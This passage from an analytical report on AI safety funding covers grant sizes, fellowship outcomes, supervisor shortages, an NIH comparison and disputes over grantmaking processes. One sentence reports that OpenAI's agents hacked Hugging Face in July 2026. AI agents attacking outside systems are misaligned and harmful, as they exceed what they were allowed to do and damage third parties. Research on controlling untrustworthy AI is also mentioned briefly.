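Each researcher may also cost more than before. Coefficient Giving says it often encourages grantees to plan for larger computing budgets and higher salaries to compete for staff. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with a Coefficient Giving grant of $68 million over three years. McAleese's two lists put Epoch's staff at 25, so if capacity means staff, the grant comes to about $300,000 a year for each of 75 people. Redwood's grant from Coefficient Giving is $35 million a year, which is $3.5 million for each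 of the 10 people on McAleese's list. The same money could employ 58 people at $600,000 each. Redwood must be planning to hire many people, buy a lot of computing, or both.

Fairly modest changes can together absorb a fourfold rise in funding without adding researchers. If, for illustration, the average grant now lasts one and a half times as long and each researcher, including computing, costs 60% more, those two changes account for a factor of 2.4. Reserves and unfilled posts would have to account for the remaining factor of 1.7.

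### Did the money cause the growth?

We can't tell from the fourfold figure whether money produces researchers, because the 2026 staff number is projected from an old trend and would be the same if Coefficient had given nothing this year.

Over a longer period, the number of researchers did grow along with funding. In 2017 there were perhaps 30 technical researchers, and the whole field was forecast to spend $9 million. By 2025 there were about 20 times as many researchers, and the donors that Manifund tracks gave about 63 times that $9 million, though the two sums cover different things.

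More researchers could also attract more money, though. Coefficient says it gives more partly because it finds more projects it likes. Progress in AI has probably increased both funding and the number of researchers, by convincing people that the problem is urgent. Philanthropy also didn't pay for all the growth. The 2025 list includes 50 people at AISI, which taxpayers fund, and 29 at Goodfire, an interpretability company with private investors. Together, those 79 people are equal to a quarter of the increase since 2022.

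The collapse of FTX in November 2022 could have been a better test, because it removed a large funder for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. If money were the main limit, hiring should have slowed in 2023. But McAleese's counts for 2022 and 2025 are too far apart to show a slowdown of a year or so.

### From a first course to a paid post

Most newcomers need some training before anyone will hire them to do safety research. The cheapest stage is an introductory course. In 2022 the team behind BlueDot Impact ran one on alignment for 342 people at £440 each, or about £150,000 in total. Eighteen of them were working on AI safety when the course began, and according to BlueDot, 123 (36%) were by early 2024.

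That is £1,400 for each of the 105 additional people, but most of them already wanted to enter the field when they applied. BlueDot thinks that most of the 20 who had shown no such interest would not be in the field without the course. If all 20 entered because of the course, each cost £7,500. The full cost of producing a researcher is higher, because many of them must have needed further training that somebody else paid for.

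At the next stage, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) runs a four-to-five-week in-person course in the programming that safety experiments require. It pays for travel and accommodation but gives no stipend. After its fourth course, ARENA reported that 4 of the 33 participants had moved straight into AI safety roles and that 24 were pursuing such roles more actively. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a grant of £245,895. If all of it paid for that one course, which isn't certain, the cost was about £7,500 per participant and £61,000 per immediate placement. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a later grant of £817,200.

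Placement rates can overstate a programme's effect. At the end of ARENA's fifth course, eight participants had firm offers of full-time safety work, but ARENA says most of them had those offers before they arrived. The course may still have made them better at their jobs. A commenter questioned whether a five-week course with all expenses paid was a cheap way for people to discover that the field doesn't suit them, when a weekend hackathon could do the same.

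MATS comes closest to a first job, because its mentors work at safety organisations and AI companies. MATS (2026) offered its autumn fellows a stipend of $5,000 a month for ten weeks and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, along with housing, meals and travel. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 and said that 80% of those who took part before 2025 now work on AI safety.

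Job outcomes looked weaker in an earlier survey, which MATS ran in 2024. It was answered by 72 former fellows, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29% were working on alignment independently, presumably often on short grants. Together they make up 78% of respondents, but only 36% of all former fellows if nobody who ignored the survey was working on alignment.

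The cost of a researcher also depends on what share of fellows would have entered the field anyway. No study has measured this share, so most rows of the table use an assumed value of half.

| Share working on alignment or safety afterwards | Share of those who would have done so anyway | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, Kidd's figure | None | $51,000 |
| 80% | Half | $102,000 |
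| 49%, with a job or internship | Half | $167,000 |
| 36%, if non-respondents had all left | Half | $227,000 |

Even the highest of these figures is less than a company researcher costs in a year. Training someone is therefore cheap compared with employing them afterwards, and a donor who pays only for training depends on someone else to pay the salary.

Some of what MATS provides may only change who gets a job. In a survey of former fellows, 32 said the programme had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their résumé, and 21 that they had gained a reference from their mentor, according to an unsigned analysis by MATS (2026). Better skills can add to the research that gets done, but a stronger résumé may only help one good candidate get a post that another would have filled. MATS warns that satisfied and successful fellows were more likely to answer the survey.

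### What BlueDot's 1,276 grants paid for

By 1 November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants, worth $9.15 million, according to Manifund. That is twice the number of people on McAleese's technical list, but very few of the grants fund a researcher. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* gives a later tally by type.

| Type | Total | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid grants | $4.3 million | 1,359 | $3,200 |
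| Career transition grants | $5.3 million | 84 | $63,000 |
| Media grants | $0.8 million | 11 | $73,000 |
| Seed grants for new projects | $1.5 million | 19 | $79,000 |

Rapid grants make up 92% of the grants and 36% of the money. The first 77 averaged about $650, and BlueDot Impact's *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports that most paid for computing or the use of commercial models. These grants help people try out research while they study or work elsewhere. Only the 84 career transition grants are specifically for people moving into full-time work.

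Even those 84 may not all be additional. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, applicants don't have to show they couldn't make the move without the money. BlueDot asks what the grant would change, such as letting someone start sooner or work full-time. That seems reasonable, since a rule that favoured people with no other options would reward poor planning. But it means some grants bring a researcher into the field a few months early rather than adding a new one.

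### Why the placement rates and the headcount don't fit together

AI safety fellowships will probably have 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If 80% of them went on to work in the field, they would add at least 1,600 people in a year, more than McAleese's entire count for 2025. The organisations on his technical list would add only about 130 posts at 21% growth.

Some graduates replace people who leave, and others go into policy or to groups that McAleese missed. Graduate totals also include some people more than once. Among 647 former fellows of nine programmes, 139 had attended at least one other programme. Seven had gone directly between ARENA and MATS, so both programmes can count the same researcher as a success, and BlueDot may do so too.

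These corrections are unlikely to close such a large gap. Most fellowships probably place far fewer people than MATS, and many of those who stay in the field probably live on short-term grants. For a donor, what happens to these graduates matters more than the number of training places. Programmes could make those outcomes much clearer by reporting how many former fellows hold a paid post two years later.

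### Money, people, supervisors or grantmakers?

Employers report a shortage even though many trained people want these jobs. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and published the results on CEA's forum. They told him that senior researchers who could supervise others were scarcest. Each supervisor can guide only a few juniors before the work suffers, so even laboratories with money to spare hire only people who need little help. Some large organisations had enough supervisors but couldn't get permission to add posts.

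A simple model shows how a shortage of supervisors could limit growth. Suppose a senior researcher can supervise four juniors, and 5% of juniors become good enough to supervise others each year. A laboratory with 5 seniors and 20 juniors would have 6 seniors and room for 24 juniors after a year. It would grow from 25 people to 30, or by 20%, which is close to the rate McAleese found. If 10% of juniors became supervisors each year, it would grow by 40%.

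In this model, a larger grant produces more researchers only if it helps seniors supervise more people (for example, by funding research managers), helps juniors develop faster, or brings in seniors from outside the field. Recruiting a senior researcher from another safety laboratory just moves the shortage to that laboratory. Newcomers can need a lot of supervision. MATS, for example, matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, though the mentors also have other jobs.

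Kidd argues that a lack of strong founders, field-builders and grantmakers keeps the field small, and that the result is "a highly elite set of programs and job market" (Kidd). A founder creates new posts, which a supervisor in an existing laboratory usually can't do. But a new laboratory needs supervisors too, so more founders wouldn't remove the problem that Teichman's interviewees described.

The case for more grantmakers rests mostly on how much money each one has to give away. According to Manifund, 43 people work on Coefficient's AI grantmaking teams, which have $1 billion to commit, or about $23 million per person. The OpenAI Foundation had publicly named three people in its AI programme, for which Manifund expects $250 million in 2026. People with that much to give away have a strong reason to prefer a few large grants to many small ones. BlueDot is an exception, making small grants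 with what Manifund estimates is the equivalent of one full-time employee and deciding on rapid grants in five days on average. A mistake on one of these grants wastes far less money than a mistake on a $20 million grant.

Money is still scarce for some people. MATS told donors that Coefficient funded it well but that it wanted more to expand. Unknown individuals and small groups, like the endorsed applicants whom grantmaking.ai couldn't fund, have a stronger claim to be short of money. A lack of grantmakers affects them in much the same way as a lack of money, because either way they don't get a grant.

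Employers may also overlook experienced people from other fields. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, who called entering the field the most complicated career change they had made. Hiring managers told Teichman that they relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trusted. An engineering manager from a bank has neither, even if they could supervise a team well. So some of the shortage of senior people may come from employers failing to recognise them. This probably doesn't explain the whole shortage, because someone can know how to run a team without knowing which safety experiments are worth doing.

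Most of this evidence comes from people with something to gain. MATS wants support for its training programmes, and Coefficient is recruiting grantmakers. The interviews are still more convincing than the rest, because finding a shortage of supervisors doesn't help a programme that mostly trains juniors. Supervision is probably the tightest limit for established technical laboratories, while newcomers and small projects are more often limited by money or a grantmaker's attention.

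AI could reduce the number of researchers that a grant supports. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior researchers who mainly run experiments to fall within two to five years, as AI takes over more of that work. Senior engineers already get more from AI tools than juniors do, because they notice bad code that juniors often accept. A laboratory might then sensibly spend a large grant on computing instead of junior staff, and funding per researcher would rise even if the research improved. But the field would lose some of the jobs in which juniors learn to supervise.

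### The doubling of the NIH budget

The US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, between 1998 and 2003, then let it level off. Medical research was already a large, established field, so the episode shows what a fast increase can do when money isn't the only limit. The approximate figures below cover applications for new or renewed research project grants.

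| Year | NIH budget | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $13.6 billion | 24,000 | 7,500 | 31% |
| 2003 | $27.1 billion | 35,000 | 10,400 | 30% |
| 2006 | $28.5 billion | 46,000 | 9,100 | 20% |

Doubling the NIH budget increased the number of awards a year by only about 40%, partly because the average grant grew. Success rates didn't improve, because applications rose just as fast as awards. Universities had built new laboratories and hired scientists they expected to win NIH grants. When the budget stopped growing, those scientists kept applying, and by 2006 only one application in five succeeded.

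The doubling did produce more researchers, but many arrived late. American universities awarded about 5,800 doctorates in the biological sciences in 1998, about 5,700 in 2003 and about 7,800 in 2008. A doctorate takes five or six years, so students who had started when money was plentiful graduated when grants were much harder to win.

The change was more abrupt because the NIH usually pays for each year of a grant out of that year's budget. The money for new grants each year therefore equals the money freed by expiring grants plus any increase in the budget. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year, all on four-year grants, and starts $25 million of new grants each year. If its budget doubles at a steady rate over five years, it has about $66 million for new grants in the fifth year, including $26 million from that year's budget increase. If the budget then stays at $200 million, only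 the $42 million freed by expiring grants is available for new ones the next year. New grants fall by more than a third even though the budget has not been cut. Actual NIH awards fell less sharply than this.

AI safety could face something similar if giving levels off. Redwood's and Epoch's grants will probably both need renewing by the end of the decade. If Coefficient kept committing $1 billion a year, renewals for laboratories that had grown in the meantime would take up more of the money, leaving less for newcomers, who already face fierce competition. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its 120 places in summer 2026, a success rate of 5.5%, far below the NIH's even after the doubling.

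The comparison with the NIH has limits. MATS trains people in ten weeks, so programmes like it can adjust the number of newcomers much faster than a university can. AI safety started with a few hundred people and can recruit from the much larger field of machine learning, which helps with the shortage of experienced staff. Congress controlled nearly all of the NIH's money, while safety laboratories may soon be able to approach donors who have become rich from Anthropic shares. However, many of those donors could lose money at the same time.

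Safety researchers who can't find a post also have better alternatives than most biologists did, since AI companies want many of the same skills. That helps the researchers but might hurt the field, because someone who leaves to work on more powerful models could add to the problem that donors paid to solve, whereas a biologist who leaves research doesn't make disease worse. In the 2024 survey, only 1.4% of former MATS fellows who replied were working to make AI more capable. A rough check of about 650 people from several fellowships found around 30, or 4.5%, at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Both shares are small, but they come from years when funding for safety work was growing.

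## How does funding on a larger scale change the field's organisations?

More than half of Coefficient Giving's grants of over $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. A few nonprofits now have budgets that rival those of government AI bodies. Redwood's budget, for example, is $35 million a year, more than twice CAISI's this year.

| Recipient | Coefficient's grant | Length | What it pays for |
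|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, including $52 million with conditions | No figure | 40 to 80 staff working on alignment theory and experiments |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | 2 years | More research on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | 3 years | Roughly three times the capacity, and new work on the economics of AI |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million to start | No figure | Bringing leading mathematicians into AI safety |

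### Resolution

Resolution started in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Geoffrey Irving left AISI to lead it. Its researchers want better grounds for trusting an AI system than good behaviour in tests.

One method they study is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Theorists may be able to show that the best debating strategy is safe, but that doesn't help if ordinary training never leads the systems to adopt it. Resolution therefore wants people who study debate to work alongside people who study how neural networks learn. If they worked in separate organisations and shared findings every six months, they might do so only a few times before superintelligence arrives. A large organisation can also spread the cost of the security that AI companies may demand before they let outsiders use their best models.

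Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million as the base grant. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Resolution originally hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. At $600,000 per person, a staff of 60 would cost $36 million a year, so the base grant would last three years. It could run out sooner, because Resolution wants AI systems to do much of the research and will have to pay to use them. Resolution plans no large training runs.

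The conditions protect Coefficient if Resolution can't find enough good people. They also give Resolution a reason to hire quickly, possibly from other safety groups. All seven of its named founders came from AISI or from Timaeus, a smaller alignment nonprofit, so the founding team added nobody to the field. Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. It doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, so it will use up the supply of supervisors without training many new ones.

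Resolution argues that AI will let each researcher do far more. Coding systems can now run many experiments, and frontier models have made progress in mathematics. But it also says automated research may not work in time, because models still lack the judgement to choose good problems and some of their mistakes are hard to catch.

### Redwood, Epoch and the mathematicians

When Coefficient approved the new grant, Redwood already had one for $36 million, which it received in November 2025, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. If the two grants don't overlap, Coefficient committed more than $106 million to Redwood in under a year.

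Redwood has also taken on urgent, unplanned work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the attack. A laboratory with long-term funding can move people onto such an investigation more easily than one that owes a funder a particular project.

Epoch plans to triple its capacity, which roughly matches the increase in its funding from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving says the new grant is more than double what it gave Epoch over the previous four years. The earlier support therefore averaged less than $8.5 million a year, while the new grant averages $22.7 million a year, at least 2.7 times as much.

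Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, got his first $10 million 12 days after his first conversation with Coefficient. His institute could bring in senior people from outside the field, which Resolution's founding team did not do. Those recruits would still need time to learn which safety problems matter, and a famous mathematician may not want to supervise beginners in a new subject.

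FAR.AI has five named backers, while Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now. Having several backers spreads the risk only if no single one supplies most of the money.

### Project Tailwind

Coefficient is also looking for people to start new organisations. It launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 with a list of initiatives it wants to fund, and it hopes to attract staff from the leading AI companies. According to Manifund, founders can get $200,000 to $2 million to start, $2 million to $20 million at the next stage, and $20 million to more than $200 million to expand. There is no deadline, though Coefficient may stop taking submissions if it gets too many. It automatically filters out submissions that seem to be AI-generated or have nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI.

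The top stage matters because it lets a successful founder grow without changing funders. Halcyon Futures, which also helps start organisations, offers nonprofits up to $3 million, and BlueDot offers new projects up to $200,000, so the founders they back soon need money from other funders. Coefficient can save a good founder months of fundraising, but that founder may never have to persuade anyone outside Coefficient that the organisation should exist.

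### Who approves the grants?

Coefficient now usually needs only two people to agree on a grant. Resolution's took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

Requiring fewer approvals helps unusual projects as well as fast-moving ones. Suppose each person has a 50% chance of approving a good but unusual project and a 20% chance of approving a bad one, and that they judge independently. If three people must agree, the good project gets funded 12.5% of the time and the bad one 0.8%. If only two must agree, those figures rise to 25% and 4%. The good project's chances double, but the bad project becomes five times as likely to get funded. That may be worthwhile for a $1 million grant, but it's riskier for a $100 million one.

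The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses part-time evaluators, called recommenders, and an unusual method called the S-process. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* explains that each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good an extra dollar would do as the grant gets larger. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders to set how much to defer to each one. Software then calculates the grants.

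Suppose a recommender has $1.5 million to allocate. For laboratory A, the first dollar is worth 10 points, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $2 million. For laboratory B, the first dollar is worth 5 points, and the value falls steadily to zero at $1 million. The best split gives A $1.25 million and B $250,000, because another dollar would then be worth 3.75 points at either laboratory. If the recommender carelessly draws A's curve so that it reaches zero at $1 million, A gets about $830,000 and B about $670,000.

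Mistakes like this seem to happen. A recommender from the 2026 round wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that a colleague's first curves assigned no value to funding beyond $1.7 million for any applicant. The colleague changed some of the curves after a discussion. Another recommender, who thought the story might be about him, commented that the figure made more sense in context.

Oliver Habryka designed Lightcone Commons to keep the S-process but make it less work. It had fifteen part-time evaluators by November 2026, according to Manifund, and aims to run a round every month. Funders pay a fee of up to 5% on top of their grants, including 2% for the evaluators. The first round was expected to distribute about $45 million, so each evaluator would earn up to $60,000 on average. A percentage fee gives evaluators a reason to want bigger rounds, but it also pays for work that other funders might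 expect volunteers to do.

Lightcone Commons originally expected its first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. By 1 November it had told at least one recipient about a grant but had not published a list of results, so it's too early to compare its choices with those of the older fund.

### The dispute over the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

*SFF is very suboptimal* mostly criticises how long the fund's process takes and the software it uses. The fund told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the author found that the required tasks took much longer. One task was to skim 150 to 200 applications in an hour and score each for interest, which allows about 20 seconds per application. The software sometimes deleted the author's changes. Applications were so long that recommenders often relied on AI summaries. Applicants waited five months for a decision.

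Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, accepted some of this and disputed the rest. It had received about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but required each recommender to form an opinion on only 50. Its edit log showed that one of the author's notes had reverted to an earlier version and three had lost text. SFC argued that shorter forms would attract more careless applications, and that applicants in a hurry could get a quick "speculation grant". It had approved more than $8 million in these grants in April and May.

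The critic guessed that the fund's choices achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money. Another recommender from the round endorsed the criticism, but a commenter used to applying to the NIH found the application form easy by comparison. Neither side showed that the round funded the wrong projects.

A second disagreement was about control. SFC had decided that it could refuse to arrange a grant that recommenders supported if it thought the risks outweighed the benefits. It asked a panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 of the proposals and at first told recommenders that the panel could approve or veto grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls that a miscommunication and says the panel's views were never binding. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility and admitted that the process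 had caused delays and a backlash, and that SFC had turned down some applications its evaluators recommended.

SFC argues that it is responsible for the effects of the grants it arranges. It doesn't want to support people who advocate violence, or work likely to inflame public debate about AI. The critic objected to rules meant to limit advocacy's share of the money, saying they wasted evaluators' time and might exclude good projects.

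SFC has a reasonable case for refusing dangerous grants, but the panel wasn't a good way to decide which grants were dangerous. It consisted of nine organisations that SFC had recommended for funding or worked with before, and five of them are anonymous. The panel members could have been judging their competitors. Anonymity lets those five speak freely, but it also stops applicants from pointing out any conflict of interest.

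The round's budget was hard to predict too. SFC expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million and recommended $63 million. It expected $2 million to $4 million for the Freedom Track, one of three groups of recommenders with different themes, which ended up with $31 million. Every eligible application went to all three tracks, so the Freedom Track's large total probably reflects the funders' trust in its recommenders more than a large number of applications about freedom. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* also underestimated the 2024 round, giving an estimate of $5 million to $15 million when the round distributed almost $20 million. Applicants who decide not to apply because of the published estimate may be giving up too soon.

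### Does one dominant funder narrow research?

Coefficient strongly influences which topics can support a large team, though a researcher can still choose a topic it dislikes. It finds most grants through its own research rather than open applications, and it encourages the people it funds to propose bigger budgets. Project Tailwind's list of wanted organisations gives founders a strong reason to start one of those.

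Good Ventures also avoids some conservative AI policy work. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on Coefficient's AI grants, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that the limits were fuzzy, that his team often recommended conservative groups to other donors, and that this area was held back more by a shortage of promising projects than by a lack of money. Those groups might reply that fewer people propose projects when the largest funder is unlikely to pay for them.

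The grants are evidence that larger funding hasn't narrowed the field. Resolution works on theory, Redwood on controlling systems that may be untrustworthy, and Epoch on measuring AI progress. Resolution also plans to give some of its money to outside researchers, and its research directors will have a lot of freedom over topics and hiring, though they all report to Irving. Resolution says that most safety research inside AI companies has converged on too few ideas, nearly all of them experimental. If that is right, Coefficient's biggest safety grant, which went to Resolution, has made the field broader.

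Coefficient probably narrows the range of assumptions in the field more than the range of topics. It encourages organisations to expand now because its leaders expect powerful AI soon. If they are wrong, many organisations will have hired too fast at the same time, and slower work, such as training doctoral students, will have received too little support. Coefficient reduces this risk by having only one team plan specifically for powerful AI arriving early, while its other AI teams plan for a range of dates.

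Other funders add less independence than you might expect from how many there are. Moskovitz paid for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. The evaluators also overlap, as Nate Soares and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz appear both among the Lightcone evaluators and in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. But Jaan Tallinn, who paid for the rest of the 2026 round, has his own priorities, including speed limits on AI development and ways to switch systems off.

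### Does company money compromise research?

Company funders can influence research by choosing which questions get money, even without changing anyone's results. Mercor's safety fund, for instance, accepts startups only if they don't compete with Mercor by selling AI training data. The OpenAI Foundation has no way for safety researchers to apply. It also has no public list of its AI safety grants, so outsiders can't check whether it supports OpenAI's critics.

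An intermediary can choose grants in place of the company funding them, but the arrangement may not last. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, set up a safety fund of more than $10 million in 2023. The independent Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, and the Forum took over after Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing. Manifund reports that the fund now seems to be winding down.

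None of this shows that company money has corrupted a finding. Companies sometimes pay for research that could embarrass them, and OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project went into a pool run by AISI, so OpenAI has less say over individual grants than if it funded researchers directly.

Refusing company money doesn't remove the dependence either. Resolution chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so that it could speak loudly if it found alignment was failing. But its researchers will use OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and they may need early access to models the companies haven't released. A company that disliked Resolution's conclusions could refuse that access. Some of Coefficient's grant will also pay AI companies for the use of their models.

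### Do governments favour security testing?

Britain's AISI probably spends most of its budget on measuring risk, by the estimate given earlier, which suggests that governments favour this work. Ministers can use a test result in a decision next month, while a theorem about training might not be useful for years.

The Alignment Project is the main evidence to the contrary. UK AISI defines the project's subject as building AI that follows people's intentions and stays under human control, which is much broader than looking for security flaws. The 60 grants included work in economics and learning theory. So governments can fund basic alignment research when they employ people who want to do it.

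Irving and at least two members of AISI's alignment team left to help found Resolution, and more of the team are joining them. The team had run the Alignment Project, whose planned second round didn't open in 2026. The departures may have contributed to that, though changed priorities could also explain it. Coefficient's grant to Resolution may leave AISI more focused on testing, even if ministers never intended that.

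### Safeguards for independence

Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, which could give it a financial interest in the policies it supports. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures would keep the shares. Instead, they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. Manifund, citing the charity's website, reports that Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

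This is better than keeping the shares, but it may not fully remove Coefficient's financial interest in them, because Coefficient also funds the malaria charity directly. If the shares gain $50 million and Coefficient then gives the charity $50 million less than it had planned, Coefficient is as well off as if it had kept them. It could avoid this by fixing its other malaria grants in advance, whatever happens to the shares. The default also doesn't cover what Moskovitz and Tuna own personally.

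Astralis does not accept money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. This makes it harder to accuse Astralis of working for any of them, but the rule could become very expensive, because Anthropic's staff are likely to be among the field's largest new donors. Astralis will have to reach its $100 million target for 2027 without them.

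In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund began using matching pledges to encourage grantees to find other supporters. It might promise two dollars for each dollar a group raises elsewhere, up to a limit. The critic of the 2026 round thought that most recommenders didn't understand how the pledges worked, so the amounts may not reflect what recommenders wanted.

Having several funders protects a researcher only if the funders decide separately. After the fund withdrew its recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth in October, he kept the speculation grant it had already paid but lost the rest. Another funder could still support him, unless all funders react to the same statements in the same way.

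### Who is moving between sectors?

The clearest recent movement of staff is from government and small nonprofits to large nonprofits. Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before AISI and Resolution. Daniel Murfet, another of Resolution's founders, gave up a permanent university post in mathematics to join Timaeus. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic rates, though it won't match the shares that the leading AI companies offer.

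Grantmakers also change jobs. Michael Belinsky, the programme head at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation. Schmidt Sciences, whose grant decisions were late, had not named his successor by November. When so few people choose grants, one resignation can delay dozens of research projects.

These cases don't show how many people move in each direction. Project Tailwind is trying to get more people to leave AI companies. That would help the field more than moving people between safety groups, unless the founders were already doing good safety work at those companies.

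### What happens when the main funder leaves?

How much harm a funder's departure does depends on how much notice it gives and who can take over. FTX's grantees had no warning of its collapse. When Coefficient stopped running its grants for career changes in September 2026, it passed the programme to BlueDot, along with money to support it, so people could still apply. BlueDot now makes the decisions, but it relies heavily on funding from Coefficient, which gave it $25.6 million in 2025.

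A small organisation that loses a funder can often find another. The average recommendation in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round was about $550,000, enough to keep a few people employed for a year.

The largest organisations are now too large to be rescued that way. Together, Redwood's and Epoch's grants average about $58 million a year, and Resolution would need roughly another $36 million with 60 staff. The total of $94 million is one and a half times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its whole 2026 round. Resolution hopes to diversify its funding later, and it names the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock-market listing as possible sources of new philanthropy. If Coefficient stopped funding these three organisations before other donors were giving more, they might have to choose between cutting staff and relying on money from the AI companies' owners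 and employees.
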